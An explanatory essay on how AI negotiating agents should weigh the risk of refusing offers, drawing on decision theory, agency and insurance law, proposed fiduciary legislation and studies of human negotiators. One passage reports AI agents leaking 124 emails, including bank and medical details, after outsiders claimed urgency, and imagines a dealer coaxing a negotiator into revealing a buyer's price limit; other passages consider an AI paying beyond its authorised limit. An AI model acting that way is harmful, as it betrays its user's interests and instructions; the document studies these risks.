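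The difference in the totals comes from two groups of buyers. About 500 get the car under either policy, and they save $500 each if the AI offers $8,500, or $250,000 in total. About 167 others get the car only if the AI offers $9,000, and they gain $1,000 each, or $167,000 in total. The harder policy, offering $8,500, therefore produces $83,000 more overall.

However, none of that money reaches the buyers who lose. Each buyer faces either a 50% chance of gaining $1,500 or a 67% chance of gaining $1,000, whether the AI has one client or a million. A buyer who prefers the second option has no reason to change her mind just because 999 strangers are in the same position. Thoma makes the same point about her own cases, where a designer's decision to impose risk neutrality leaves each person's possible outcomes and their probabilities unchanged, so a risk-averse user would not endorse it.

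The total would matter to the buyer if she shared in it. If the firm pooled all the gains and divided them equally, each client would receive about $750 under the harder policy and $667 under the softer one, with hardly any risk, and even a cautious client should prefer the $750. Without such a pool, the larger total doesn't justify the harder policy for a cautious user who bargains once.

There is another reason to doubt that the developer's position favours $8,500. The rescue example counts lives, which all matter equally, but some dollars may matter more than others. The buyer with square-root utility values the $8,500 offer as much as a certain $375 and the $9,000 offer as much as a certain $444. If that is because her first $1,000 does her more good than her second, a developer who adds up the good done to 1,000 such buyers should also choose $9,000. The two perspectives conflict only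 if the buyers value each dollar equally and dislike the gamble itself.

The result also depends on whose gains the developer counts. If sellers' gains are included, offers of $9,000 produce a total of about $1.33 million, compared with $1.13 million for offers of $8,500, because fewer good deals fail. A regulator concerned with both sides of the market would therefore favour the $9,000 offers, for reasons unrelated to anyone's attitude to risk.

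Finally, a large number of negotiations reduces risk only if they are independent. If demand has risen and no seller will now take less than $8,600, all 1,000 buyers lose the car. Having one AI bargain for everyone makes this more likely, since it will repeat any mistaken estimate in every negotiation.

Thoma thinks both perspectives have drawbacks. Designing for the individual user respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and may require risk settings that users can adjust. But designers then have to disregard the total result, even though they know it will almost certainly be worse. Designing for the total gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leaves users with results they would not have chosen. In a shorter article, Thoma says the right answer may vary by context.

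The user's perspective seems the better starting point for an AI negotiator. A self-driving car puts pedestrians at risk as well as its owner, so regulators have good reason to consider its effects on everyone. But an AI that negotiates a car purchase is spending the buyer's money on the buyer's car, and its other clients have no claim to the money or the car.

An exception may arise when one client's negotiation affects the next, as it does with dealers who meet the AI every week. Thoma notes that where choices interact in this way, users may have reason to accept a common rule. Even a cautious buyer could agree that the AI should never raise a final offer, because dealers would otherwise refuse the first one and wait for a higher one. But she would still want that final offer to be $9,000, and the rule doesn't commit her to $8,500.

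### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an AI that takes risks for people. A proxy represents its user, so its developer should design it to share the user's attitude to risk. An estate executor is a human example. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or tightly limits the range of attitudes it can have. Clatterbuck and colleagues model this on the menu of investment funds in an American workplace pension, where experts put together a few portfolios and the saver picks one.

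An AI negotiator has features of both. It speaks to the dealer on the buyer's behalf, and if it walks away, she has walked away too. This favours the proxy model, since Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a representative owes its client a special duty to act as she would. But a buyer who wants a cheap car and stays anonymous until the price is settled may care only about the result.

Tools have a practical advantage because a developer can test a fixed design many times and publish its record, whereas a proxy fitted to one person has no comparable record. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014, along with the maximum loss for each type of portfolio. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a maximum loss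 of 44%. A similar table for car buyers would have to show how often each negotiator loses the car and how much it gains when it succeeds.

Developers can also combine the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list several possibilities, including a proxy that refuses to adopt unreasonable attitudes and a default that shifts partway towards the user's own attitude. A menu also eases the moral proxy problem, because the developer can work out what each policy does across thousands of negotiations while the buyer decides which gamble to take in hers. The developer must still decide which policy to use for buyers who don't choose.

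### How people take risks for others

Human practice offers little guidance on that default. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total, that compared the choices people made for themselves with those they made for someone who had no say. Overall, people took as much risk for others as for themselves.

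The results behind that average differed by kind of decision. People took more risk for others than for themselves in interpersonal matters, such as whether a friend should ask someone out, and less in medical decisions. In financial decisions, they took more risk for others when there was money to win and less when there was money to lose.

People tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble to avoid losses, so both financial results suggest that they are closer to risk-neutral when choosing for others. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, an experiment with real consequences for the recipients, also found that risk-averse participants took more risks for others and risk-seeking participants took fewer, though only when the other person was a stranger. Pavel Atanasov's earlier meta-analysis, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*,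 covered just 18 studies and found more caution for others overall. But the difference was significant only where losses were possible, which fits the pattern Batteux and colleagues found.

People also don't seem to defer much to the preferences of those they choose for. In *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little relation to the choices they made for those others.

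An AI that imitated human choosers might therefore take different risks on the same purchase depending on how the buyer described it. It might take more risk if she described a price of $8,800 as a saving of $1,200, and less if she described losing the car as losing something she already thinks of as hers. The financial experiments also mostly involved small sums, so they are weak evidence about how people would choose for someone buying a house.

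### Small purchases and large ones

Buchak says people's attitudes to risk matter most when a choice happens only once and when the bad outcomes are much worse than the others. She compares a coin flip for $10 or nothing with a certain $4. People may reasonably differ over a single choice between them, but over a long series nearly everyone should prefer the flips, which will almost certainly average close to $5 each.

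An AI that buys printer paper for an office every week can therefore maximise average gain without asking how its client feels about risk. So can one that buys 1,000 cars for a rental company, if the company can easily find the 500 cars the AI fails to buy elsewhere. The $750,000 from offering $8,500 then goes to a single principal, whose gains from the successful purchases can offset the failures. Thoma accepts that risk neutrality may be right even from the user's own perspective when the user faces the same kind of risky decision very often.

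A family buying a home is in a different position. It may buy only two or three homes, and a discount on the next one won't make up for losing this one if the children would have to change schools. A job offer can be just as hard to replace. Suppose a job is worth $20,000 a year more to a woman than her present one, and her AI considers asking for another $3,000. It expects a 60% chance that the employer will agree, a 35% chance that he will hold to his first offer and a 5% chance that he will withdraw it. Asking gains her an average of $800 in the first year, which is $1,800 of expected extra pay minus an expected loss of $1,000. Many people would ask, but someone desperate to leave her present job could sensibly decline, and the AI shouldn't make that decision for her by computing an average.

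With a medical bill, it may even be unclear which choice is more cautious. Suppose a patient owes $20,000 and the hospital offers to settle for $6,000, but she can't pay more than $4,000 without losing her flat. If her AI refuses, the hospital may lower its demand or sue her for the full amount. The philosophers Thoma surveys disagree about such cases. Jonker thinks a person's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution when we don't know her attitude to risk. Hecht thinks we may gamble on her behalf if the gamble gives her a chance of a minimally decent life that she would otherwise lack. An AI following Jonker would be inclined to accept the settlement, and one following Hecht might refuse it to give her a chance of keeping her home, but either should ask her first.

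## What does the law ask of an agent who could lose the deal?

Suppose the buyer had hired a human broker, who turned down $9,200 and lost the car. In American law the broker would be her agent, someone who acts for her, under her control, and can commit her to a contract. Judges have developed most of agency law case by case, and each state has its own version. The standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, though it isn't a statute.

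### What a broker owes the buyer

Four of the Restatement's duties bear on whether the broker may refuse an offer: obedience, loyalty, care and disclosure. Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarise them in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* before asking whether an AI could perform them.

The duty of obedience requires the broker to stay within the authority the buyer gave him and follow her lawful instructions. If she told him not to lose the car, he should have accepted $9,200, even if refusing was the better bet. If she only set a limit of $10,000, he may not pay more than that, but he can accept or refuse $9,200 without disobeying her.

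Loyalty requires a broker to act solely for the buyer, ignoring his own commission and advertising, and the way he is paid can make that difficult. Suppose the seller first asked for $10,500 and the broker earns a share of any saving from that figure. Accepting $9,200 saves $1,300. Refusing once more has a 75% chance of bringing the price down to $8,800, which makes the average saving $1,275. The broker therefore earns slightly more on average by accepting, although the buyer does better on average if the broker refuses. A broker who wants to advertise a high average saving on completed purchases has the opposite incentive, to refuse.

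The duty of care requires the diligence and competence that people expect of an agent in similar circumstances, but it doesn't require the agent to guarantee a result. A broker who checked recent sales, made a sensible estimate of the risk and still lost the car has probably done nothing wrong. A broker may have breached the duty, though, by never asking whether anybody else was coming to see the car. The duty also leaves the agent a lot of discretion. Accepting and refusing $9,200 differ by only $100 in average gain, so it is hard to imagine a court finding either choice careless.

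In a case that close, the duty to disclose may protect the buyer better than the duty of care. An agent must keep the principal informed of facts that matter to the job, and the $9,200 offer and the rival customer are surely among them. If the broker passes both on, the buyer can make the choice herself.

A broker who breaches a duty to the buyer must compensate her for the resulting harm, and may have to hand over any profit he made from the breach. But if he kept within his authority and breached no duty, she bears the consequences, even of judgement calls she would not have made, such as a reasonable refusal that loses the deal.

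### Who decides whether to settle?

Lawyers work under a stricter rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, the client decides whether to settle a civil case and the lawyer must abide by that decision. The lawyer must also promptly tell the client about any settlement offer received, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to accept or reject it.

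The rule leaves the decision to settle with the client, so his attitude to risk prevails. Korobkin gives the example of a plaintiff who has a 75% chance of winning $100,000. His lawyer may think that $50,000 is far too little, and may be right that it is below the average outcome of $75,000, however well or badly lawyers predict verdicts in general. The lawyer can advise him to hold out, but if he wants to take the $50,000 and stop worrying, the case settles.

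These rules don't apply to an AI buying a car. If they did, the AI would have to message the buyer at work about the $9,200 and wait for her answer. That would often be worth doing, since a message takes seconds and the car may be hard to replace. But if she had to approve every reply to a dealer, she would gain little by having the AI negotiate for her.

The buyer could avoid this by using the exception for advance authority. She could tell the AI to accept anything up to $8,800, refuse anything over $10,000 and ask her about offers in between. An instruction such as "get me the best price under $10,000" is harder to interpret. It presumably allows ordinary counter-offers, which Sebenius would call tactical refusals. It is much less clear whether it also allows a refusal that the AI thinks has a 25% chance of ending the talks, and a careful human agent would probably check with her first.

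### When the insurer decides

A driver who buys liability insurance usually gives the insurer full control over defending and settling claims against him. If the insurer refuses a settlement offer and loses at trial, it pays up to the policy limit and the driver owes any amount above that. Courts have spent decades deciding when such a refusal is wrongful, so these cases are the closest legal precedent for an AI that turns down a deal on someone else's behalf.

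Take a driver with a $100,000 policy. An injured pedestrian offers to settle for $90,000. At trial she has a 40% chance of winning $300,000 and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Ignoring legal costs, the insurer and the driver can expect to pay:

| | If they settle | On average, if they go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Driver | $0 | $80,000 |
| Together | $90,000 | $120,000 |

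The insurer saves $50,000 on average by refusing, because it pays only the first $100,000 of any judgment, but the driver loses $80,000 on average. An insurer that had to pay the whole judgment would settle for $90,000 if the pedestrian's chance of winning was above 30%. One that cares only about its own share would refuse unless her chance was above 90%. If her chance is between 30% and 90%, refusing saves the insurer money on average but leaves the insurer and driver worse off in total.

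The Supreme Court of California addressed this problem in *Comunale v. Traders & General* (1958). A truck driver had hit two pedestrians, who offered to settle for $4,000. His insurer refused because it thought the policy didn't cover the accident, and a court then awarded the pedestrians $26,250. The policy did cover the accident, but $15,000 of the award exceeded its limits. The Supreme Court made the insurer pay that as well. It held that every contract contains an implied promise of good faith, and that an insurer breaks that promise if it turns down a reasonable settlement despite a great risk of a judgment above the limits.

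In *Crisci v. Security Insurance* (1967), the same court asked whether a prudent insurer without policy limits would have accepted the offer. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 2334. Bad Faith (Third Party)* (2026), still quotes this test, which lawyers call the "disregard the limits" rule. Under it, the insurer of the driver with the $100,000 policy compares $90,000 with $120,000 and should settle.

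An insurer that refuses a reasonable settlement offer is not excused by an honest mistake about what the policy covers. In *Johansen v. California State Auto. Assn. Inter-Ins. Bureau* (1975), a woman hurt in a car crash had offered to settle for $10,000, the policy limit. The insurer admitted that she was virtually certain to win more, but it refused because it believed the policy did not cover the car. She won nearly $34,000. The trial judge sided with the insurer because its belief was genuine. The Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed, holding that an insurer who refuses a reasonable offer because it believes the policy doesn't apply does so at its own risk.

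California courts are more forgiving of other errors. Under *Pinto v. Farmers*, a 2021 decision quoted in the Judicial Council's notes, an insurer that fails to accept a reasonable offer is liable only if its conduct was also unreasonable. An older decision in the same notes allows for "an honest, innocent mistake".

### How far may the insurer haggle?

The American Law Institute has also restated this area of law. The ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions* reproduces the relevant section from a late draft, with hypothetical cases illustrating the duty in negotiations. Under the draft, a reasonable decision is one that an insurer would make if it alone had to pay the full judgment. The insurer should weigh each realistic trial outcome by its probability, as best it can.

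In the first case, the policy limit is $75,000 and the claimant offers to settle for $45,000. She has a 30% chance of winning about $150,000, so her claim is worth $45,000 on average. The insurer refuses and a jury awards her $175,000. The draft would let a court hold the insurer liable, even though the claimant had probably been going to lose. The draft is clearer than the California instruction, under which an offer is reasonable if the judgment was "likely" to exceed it. A juror who took "likely" to mean more than 50% might excuse the insurer in the $90,000 example, where the driver had a 60% chance of winning. Other California decisions use the phrase "substantial likelihood", which fits the claimant's 40% chance more easily.

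The second case comes closest to an AI that holds out for better terms. The facts are the same, except that the insurer replies to the $45,000 offer with one of $35,000. Its adjuster has handled many similar claims and honestly expects the claimant to give in, but the claimant doesn't. Under the draft, a jury could find for either side, even if it believes everything the adjuster says.

How sure the adjuster should have been depends on what a trial would cost. If it costs nothing, the insurer can expect to pay $45,000 there, the same as the offer, so it loses nothing on average by trying for $35,000. But an insurer that has promised to defend the driver also pays his lawyers. If they cost $20,000, a failed counter-offer costs $20,000 more than settling would have, while a successful one saves $10,000. The adjuster should then hold out only if she is at least two thirds sure the counter-offer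 will succeed, the same confidence that a risk-neutral AI needs before it refuses $9,200. In both negotiations, the belief that the other side will give way must have good grounds as well as being honest.

How the insurer reached its decision can also affect the verdict. If the offer was borderline, the jury may hold it against the insurer that it didn't investigate the claim, ignored its own lawyer's recommendation or didn't tell the driver about the offer. An AI provider would be in a similar position if it couldn't produce a record of why its system thought the dealer would lower the price.

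Refusing an offer is riskier for the insurer than making one that is too low. Suppose a claim is worth between $30,000 and $45,000 and the claimant makes no offer to settle. If the insurer offers $35,000, it has done its duty, even if she refuses and wins $150,000. If it offers only $5,000, a jury may decide that it acted unreasonably. But the insurer owes the amount above the policy limit only if she would have accepted a reasonable offer, which is difficult to prove after the trial. Similarly, if an AI lost the seller by bidding $7,500, the car buyer might have a decent case that the bid was foolish but be unable to show what he would have accepted.

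Under the draft, an insurer also may not sacrifice one client's settlement to build a reputation for stubbornness. It must consider only the case at hand, not its interest in keeping down losses across all its claims. In *Johansen*, the court likewise ruled that an insurer may not consider its desire to reduce future settlements. By this standard, a provider whose AI refused $9,200 to build a reputation with dealers would have wronged the buyer. A rule applied to all clients might be easier to defend if she had agreed to it in advance.

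### Where the analogy fails

The insured driver doesn't care whether his insurer pays $45,000 or $90,000. He always wants it to settle within the policy limits, so the duty only has to protect him from a refusal to settle. The car buyer pays for her own car, and an AI can harm her by accepting too readily as well as by holding out too long. If the law required the AI to accept any reasonable offer, it might agree to $9,200 when the dealer was about to offer $8,800.

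The idea behind the insurance rule would still work for her if it covered both kinds of harm. The AI would negotiate as though it would pay the price itself and bear the loss if the car went to someone else. But this wouldn't determine how cautious the AI should be. The reasonable insurer in the draft is an ordinary insurance company, which handles enough claims to absorb a bad verdict. Suppose the driver in the earlier example had a $200,000 policy and the pedestrian asked for $130,000. The average judgment is still $120,000, so an insurer that disregarded the policy limit might refuse, at least if legal costs were small. The driver would then have a 40% chance of owing $100,000, which could ruin him. The rule makes the insurer count his possible losses, but it doesn't require the insurer to be as cautious about them as he would be. If a representative should follow a client's own attitude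 to risk, as the case for deference suggests, the rule would have to be more demanding.

Sellers might exploit a duty to accept, as dealers can exploit a buyer's caution. Without the duty, the insurer in the $90,000 example would pay no more than $40,000 plus whatever it saved on lawyers. The duty lets the pedestrian hold out for close to the $100,000 limit, because she knows the insurer will owe the entire judgment if it refuses and loses. The draft presents this as an advantage, since it encourages claimants to make reasonable offers within the limits. Protecting the driver also costs the insurer money, which it presumably recovers through premiums.

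A buyer who loses a car would also have more trouble proving her loss than the driver would. A jury's verdict sets the exact amount the refusal cost him, and in California he generally has no claim until a verdict exceeds the policy limit. The buyer can show that the car across town cost $9,600, but the other $400 of her loss is what lower mileage was worth to her, and a court would have only her word for that. Even if the court believed her, few people would sue over $800.

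### Do these duties bind an AI or its provider?

An AI cannot be an agent in the legal sense. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. Software isn't a legal person, and it has no assets to pay damages with.

The buyer may have to honour what the AI agrees to. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person saw the terms. The word "agent" is misleading because the statute deals with whether electronic contracts are valid and creates no duty of loyalty or care towards the person using the program.

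Some cases remain hard. If the AI pays $10,400 when the buyer's limit was $10,000, the buyer might argue that it had no authority to do so, and the dealer might argue that he couldn't have known about the limit. The statute lets people avoid the effects of some errors they make while dealing with another party's program, such as when a shopper mistypes an order and gets no chance to correct it. That provision doesn't obviously help a buyer whose own program made the error.

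Companies have had little success blaming their software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. But the airline had put the chatbot on its own website, and a consumer who relies on a rented negotiator is less able to check what it says.

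None of this helps a buyer whose AI reached no deal, because she has no contract to enforce or escape. She would need a claim against the AI's provider, and providers commonly write their terms to prevent one. They typically supply the software "as is", deny being the user's agent or fiduciary (someone the law requires to put another person's interests first), and cap damages at the fees paid. Under such a cap, a buyer who lost $800 using a service that costs $40 a month could recover at most $40 or so. Courts don't enforce every such clause, but she would have to sue to find out whether hers is enforceable.

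Even without the disclaimer, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges would impose a duty of loyalty on AI developers under existing agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. Their reasoning seems strongest for a company that supplies a general-purpose model and doesn't know someone is using it to buy a car. A firm that charges buyers to contact dealers and negotiate for them looks much more like a traditional broker. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that a company transacting for a user plays a similar role, but they think creating the duty would still require a statute or regulation.

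Consumer protection law applies whatever the terms of service say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2024 it took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. It could presumably do the same to a firm that made up a figure for its customers' average savings. But the FTC's cases against AI companies have mainly concerned false advertising, and an AI can bargain badly even if its maker advertised it honestly.

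### Should providers owe fiduciary duties?

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the missing duty and place it on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, since the software itself couldn't owe it. The duty would cover only tasks that a user has delegated. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence the AI, stop it from steering users towards the companies' own products or partners, and use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions unless the user consents to more. They would also need the user's consent before the AI took certain high-stakes actions.

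These obligations would address a negotiator that favoured dealers who paid its maker a commission. They would do less to address one that misjudged how far a dealer would go, since it would have no conflict of interest to disclose. The consent rule might not help either. It would require the AI to ask before completing a risky purchase, but the AI could lose a car just by refusing an offer, which might not count as executing anything. Because the framework would start in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, it might cover the patient disputing a $20,000 medical bill well before it covered anyone buying a car.

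Cheong and colleagues think current AI agents cannot meet an agent's duties. They argue that human agency involves one principal and one agent, but an AI's behaviour depends on the user, the company that trained the model, the company that runs it and the developer who built the product around it. Each may have its own interests. An AI also has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it.

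Cheong and colleagues' point about outsiders is the most troubling for a negotiator. An AI processes everything it reads in the same way and cannot reliably tell who is entitled to give it orders. They cite a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner said the request was urgent. A negotiator has to read the other side's messages constantly. A dealer who talked it into revealing the buyer's $10,000 limit would harm the buyer as much as if he had bribed a human broker to reveal it.

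However, most of this supports Genasci Smith and colleagues' decision to place the duty on companies. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a firm even if it has no effect on the firm's software, and the firm can decline to sell a negotiator that leaks its clients' limits. The division of responsibility among several companies is a more serious obstacle. A buyer may be unable to tell whether a bad refusal came from the model or from the instructions that the seller of the service gave it. But her contract is with that seller, which chose both the model and the instructions. It would seem fair for her to hold the seller responsible, and for the seller to seek compensation from the developer if the fault lay in the model.

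The duties also differ in how much they require of the technology. Cheong and colleagues argue that disclosure requires an AI to have insight into its own reasoning, which it lacks. That is a good objection if the buyer wants to know why the AI refused $9,200, but an ordinary message log is enough to show her that the dealer offered it. The duty of care is harder to apply, because there is no profession of AI negotiators to set a standard. A court could compare the AI with a competent human broker, but it would then have to decide whether to expect more of a system that can consult thousands of recent sales.

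Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for engineering that meets it instead of applying the law's rules directly to software. Some of these engineered safeguards may be more dependable than a legal duty. A human broker with a $10,000 limit can still sign for $10,400 and leave his client to sue him, whereas a payment system can reject the larger sum. Desai and Riedl also think AI systems should explain themselves in ways that let users prevent an action as well as correct it afterwards. For example, the AI might tell the buyer that it is about to refuse $9,200 and estimates a 25% risk of losing the car.

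This approach works best for obedience and disclosure, which engineers can turn into spending limits and alerts. These controls can't determine whether $9,200 is good enough. Desai and Riedl observe that computer scientists working on agents have neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include those duties when they train systems to follow human values. Testing is then needed to find out whether the training worked.

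### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before Congress, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would impose duties of both loyalty and care. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there, and it has not become law. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that an objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner's wider AI programme.

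In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Under the draft, an AI agent must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. It may not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits itself at her expense, will cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with her directions or reasonable expectations. The agent's provider must take reasonable measures to make sure the agent complies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced keeps the prudent-person standard and the other fiduciary-style duties.

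The draft covers only AI agents that deal with large online platforms, meaning those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. An AI that bought a used car through a marketplace that size would have to comply, but one that emailed a local dealer would not. The FTC would keep a register of providers and could remove those that broke the rules. It would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, which could make it worth pursuing a provider whose AI had cost thousands of people a few hundred dollars each, even though none of them would have sued.

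It is unclear how the duties would apply to a refused offer. Anyone can foresee that refusing $9,200 might lose the car, so a nervous provider might have its AI accept every price under the user's limit. But the draft prohibits conduct that "will" result in foreseeable harm, which arguably doesn't cover a refusal with a 25% risk of losing the car, and prudent people haggle. On that reading, the AI could refuse if it had good reason to expect a lower price.

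The user couldn't waive these duties by any form of consent. This would defeat the usual disclaimers, but it might also restrict a buyer who wants to take a risk. Suppose she has a good alternative across town and tells the AI to hold out for $8,000 whatever happens. The AI would have to follow her directions, act prudently and avoid foreseeable harm, and the draft doesn't rank these duties. The sensible interpretation is that a prudent agent follows a clear and lawful instruction from someone who understands the risk, but a provider worried about fines might still decide to ignore her.

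Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill leaves open when an AI can legally bind its user and who should pay if it exceeds its authority. The bill would require the AI to record its actions as it takes them and show her the records if she asks, so she might learn that it had refused the dealer's $9,200 offer. But he may have sold the car by then, and the bill's list of duties doesn't include telling her about an offer before refusing it.

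## How have human negotiating agents handled the same choice?

A judge reviews one refused offer at a time, but researchers have studied thousands. Lawsuits are useful for this research because researchers can compare the settlement offer a party refused with what it eventually got instead.

### What refusing an offer costs at trial

In *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), Kiser, Asher and McShane studied 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than it would have by accepting the other side's last offer.

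| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error | 61.2% | 24.3% |
| Average cost of an error | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |
| Average cost spread over all cases | $26,400 | $277,300 |

In the remaining 14.5% of cases, the award fell between the two sides' final positions, so neither side had made an error. Three earlier studies that the paper reviews found similar error rates of 56–65% for plaintiffs and 23–26% for defendants. A summary of about 50 years of data in Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) puts the rates at about 60% and 27%.

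These errors don't show that plaintiffs should have accepted more offers. Across all the cases, defendants' last offers averaged about $112,000 and the awards about $536,000. Plaintiffs who always took the last offer would have avoided every error but received $424,000 less on average, before legal fees. Defendants who always met the last demand would also have done worse, because those demands averaged about $667,000, or $131,000 more than the awards.

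Rare large awards can produce this pattern even if everyone judges the odds correctly. The pedestrian in the insurance example had a 40% chance of winning $300,000. If she turned down $90,000, she would gain $30,000 on average, but 60% of the time her refusal would be counted as an error.

The two sides' errors call for different corrections. Plaintiffs often lose small amounts, so they would gain from getting better at recognising weak cases. In medical malpractice, 81% of plaintiffs did no better than the offer they refused, but the average error cost only $15,200 because the defendants had offered so little. Defendants lose most of their money in a few cases. Slightly better judgement in ordinary cases would barely help them, but they could save a great deal by identifying cases that might produce an enormous award and paying more to settle them. A lawyer's percentage of correct decisions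 would not show this problem, because a defendant can be right in three cases out of four and still lose a very large sum in the other.

The same distinction applies to an AI negotiator. If it regularly pays $100 too much for cars, it needs better estimates of sellers' limits, but if it occasionally loses a house that a family can't replace, it needs to recognise such cases and stop haggling sooner in them. Making it more cautious in every negotiation would also reduce those losses, but it would then accept worse terms even when an impasse would do little harm.

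Some lawyers don't accept that these decisions were errors. The mediator Jeff Trueman points out that a number of them define success differently and would try the same cases again. Korobkin's plaintiff who wants a jury to vindicate him would probably agree. But such motives may be uncommon. Kiser and colleagues cite interviews with 735 lawyers, only three of whom mentioned vindication when explaining why their case had gone to trial.

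A more serious problem is that all these figures come from failed negotiations. Kiser and colleagues had to leave out cases that settled, because nobody knows what a court would have awarded in them, and they warn that their results may not apply to settled cases. Studying only the failures can also make negotiators look more biased than they are.

Suppose a claim is worth $50,000, and each side's lawyer is equally likely to value it at $40,000, $50,000 or $60,000, so neither is biased. A trial would cost the two sides $15,000 in total, so they settle unless the plaintiff's lawyer values the claim at over $15,000 more than the defendant's lawyer does. This happens one time in nine, when the plaintiff's lawyer values it at $60,000 and the defendant's lawyer at $40,000. A researcher who looked only at the trials would therefore find that every lawyer had been too optimistic.

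Experience doesn't seem to help much. Kiser and colleagues tested 72 possible predictors of error. The type of case and the kind of tribunal mattered, but lawyers' years in practice, law school and firm size were not in the final model. The profession also did not improve over time. In samples they took at five-year intervals, the share of cases without an error fell from 27% in 1964 to 14% in 2004.

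Lawyers who also worked as mediators did somewhat better. Of the 369 cases where one of them represented either side, 21% ended without an error, compared with 14.5% in the main sample. The comparison is rough because those cases cover 21 years and the main sample covers three.

### Pay that favours a quick deal

A homeowner who accepts an early offer never finds out what a later buyer would have paid. She often relies on an estate agent to tell her whether to wait, and the agent's interests may differ from hers.

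Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. After allowing for observable differences between the properties, agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Han and Hong (2020) cite an earlier study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas with the same result.

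Levitt and Syverson's explanation is that agents know more than their clients and have an incentive to persuade them to sell too cheaply and too quickly. An invented example shows how strong that incentive can be. A homeowner has an offer of $300,000. Her agent thinks that if she refuses it, she has an 80% chance of getting $311,100, or 3.7% more, within ten days. Otherwise the buyer will leave and she will have to take $290,000 from someone else. She pays a 6% commission on the sale price, and her agent personally keeps a quarter of it.

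| | Accept now | Refuse (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $300,000 | $306,880 |
| Homeowner's share (94%) | $282,000 | $288,467 |
| Agent's share (1.5%) | $4,500 | $4,603 |

Refusing the offer earns the homeowner an average of $6,467 more and the agent $103 more. If avoiding ten more days of phone calls and viewings is worth more than $103 to the agent, he does better by advising her to accept. He would probably wait if the house were his own.

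Incentives may not explain the whole 3.7%. Agents might look after their own homes better in ways the data don't capture, or be more patient than most sellers. Levitt and Syverson also compared only homes that sold. If agents' own homes came off the market unsold more often, the higher average price would overstate what they gained by waiting. An average over completed purchases overstates a tough AI buyer's results in the same way.

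Other forms of pay encourage agents to hold out. The theoretical paper *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who sets a minimum price and pays the agent commission only on any amount above it. The seller can gain substantially if the contract changes how the buyer bargains. A buyer who knows that the agent earns nothing at the minimum has good reason to offer more.

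But the minimum has to be set with care. Suppose the homeowner pays her agent 25% of everything above $290,000, the price she would get if the buyer left. The agent earns $2,500 by accepting $300,000 and $5,275 if he gets $311,100, so he should refuse the lower offer if he thinks the chance of getting the higher one is above 47%. Refusing also raises the homeowner's average price when the chance is above 47%.

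If the commission starts at $298,000 instead, he earns only $500 by accepting but could earn $3,275 by refusing. He should now refuse even if the chance of success is only 16%. At a 30% chance, refusing nearly doubles his average pay, to about $980, and lowers the average price by $3,670. An agent on this contract bears almost none of the cost of losing the buyer, because he would have earned little from the sale.

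Kiser and colleagues suspected that lawyers' pay matters in litigation too. Plaintiffs' error rates were generally higher in types of cases where lawyers commonly work for a share of the winnings, such as medical malpractice, than in contract cases, where the rate was 44%. But malpractice plaintiffs also won much less often, so the difference may have little to do with fees.

### Do agents hold out longer than their clients would?

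Experiments have mostly found that using agents leads to more failed deals, even though commissions may encourage agents to close early. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* (Bazerman, Neale and colleagues, 1992) compared property negotiations with an agent, with a mediator and with no intermediary. Agents raised both the selling price and the rate of impasse. Mediators, who don't represent either side, had no effect on the price.

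This is compatible with Levitt and Syverson's result, because an agent may hold out longer than an inexperienced owner selling on her own would, but not as long as he would for his own house.

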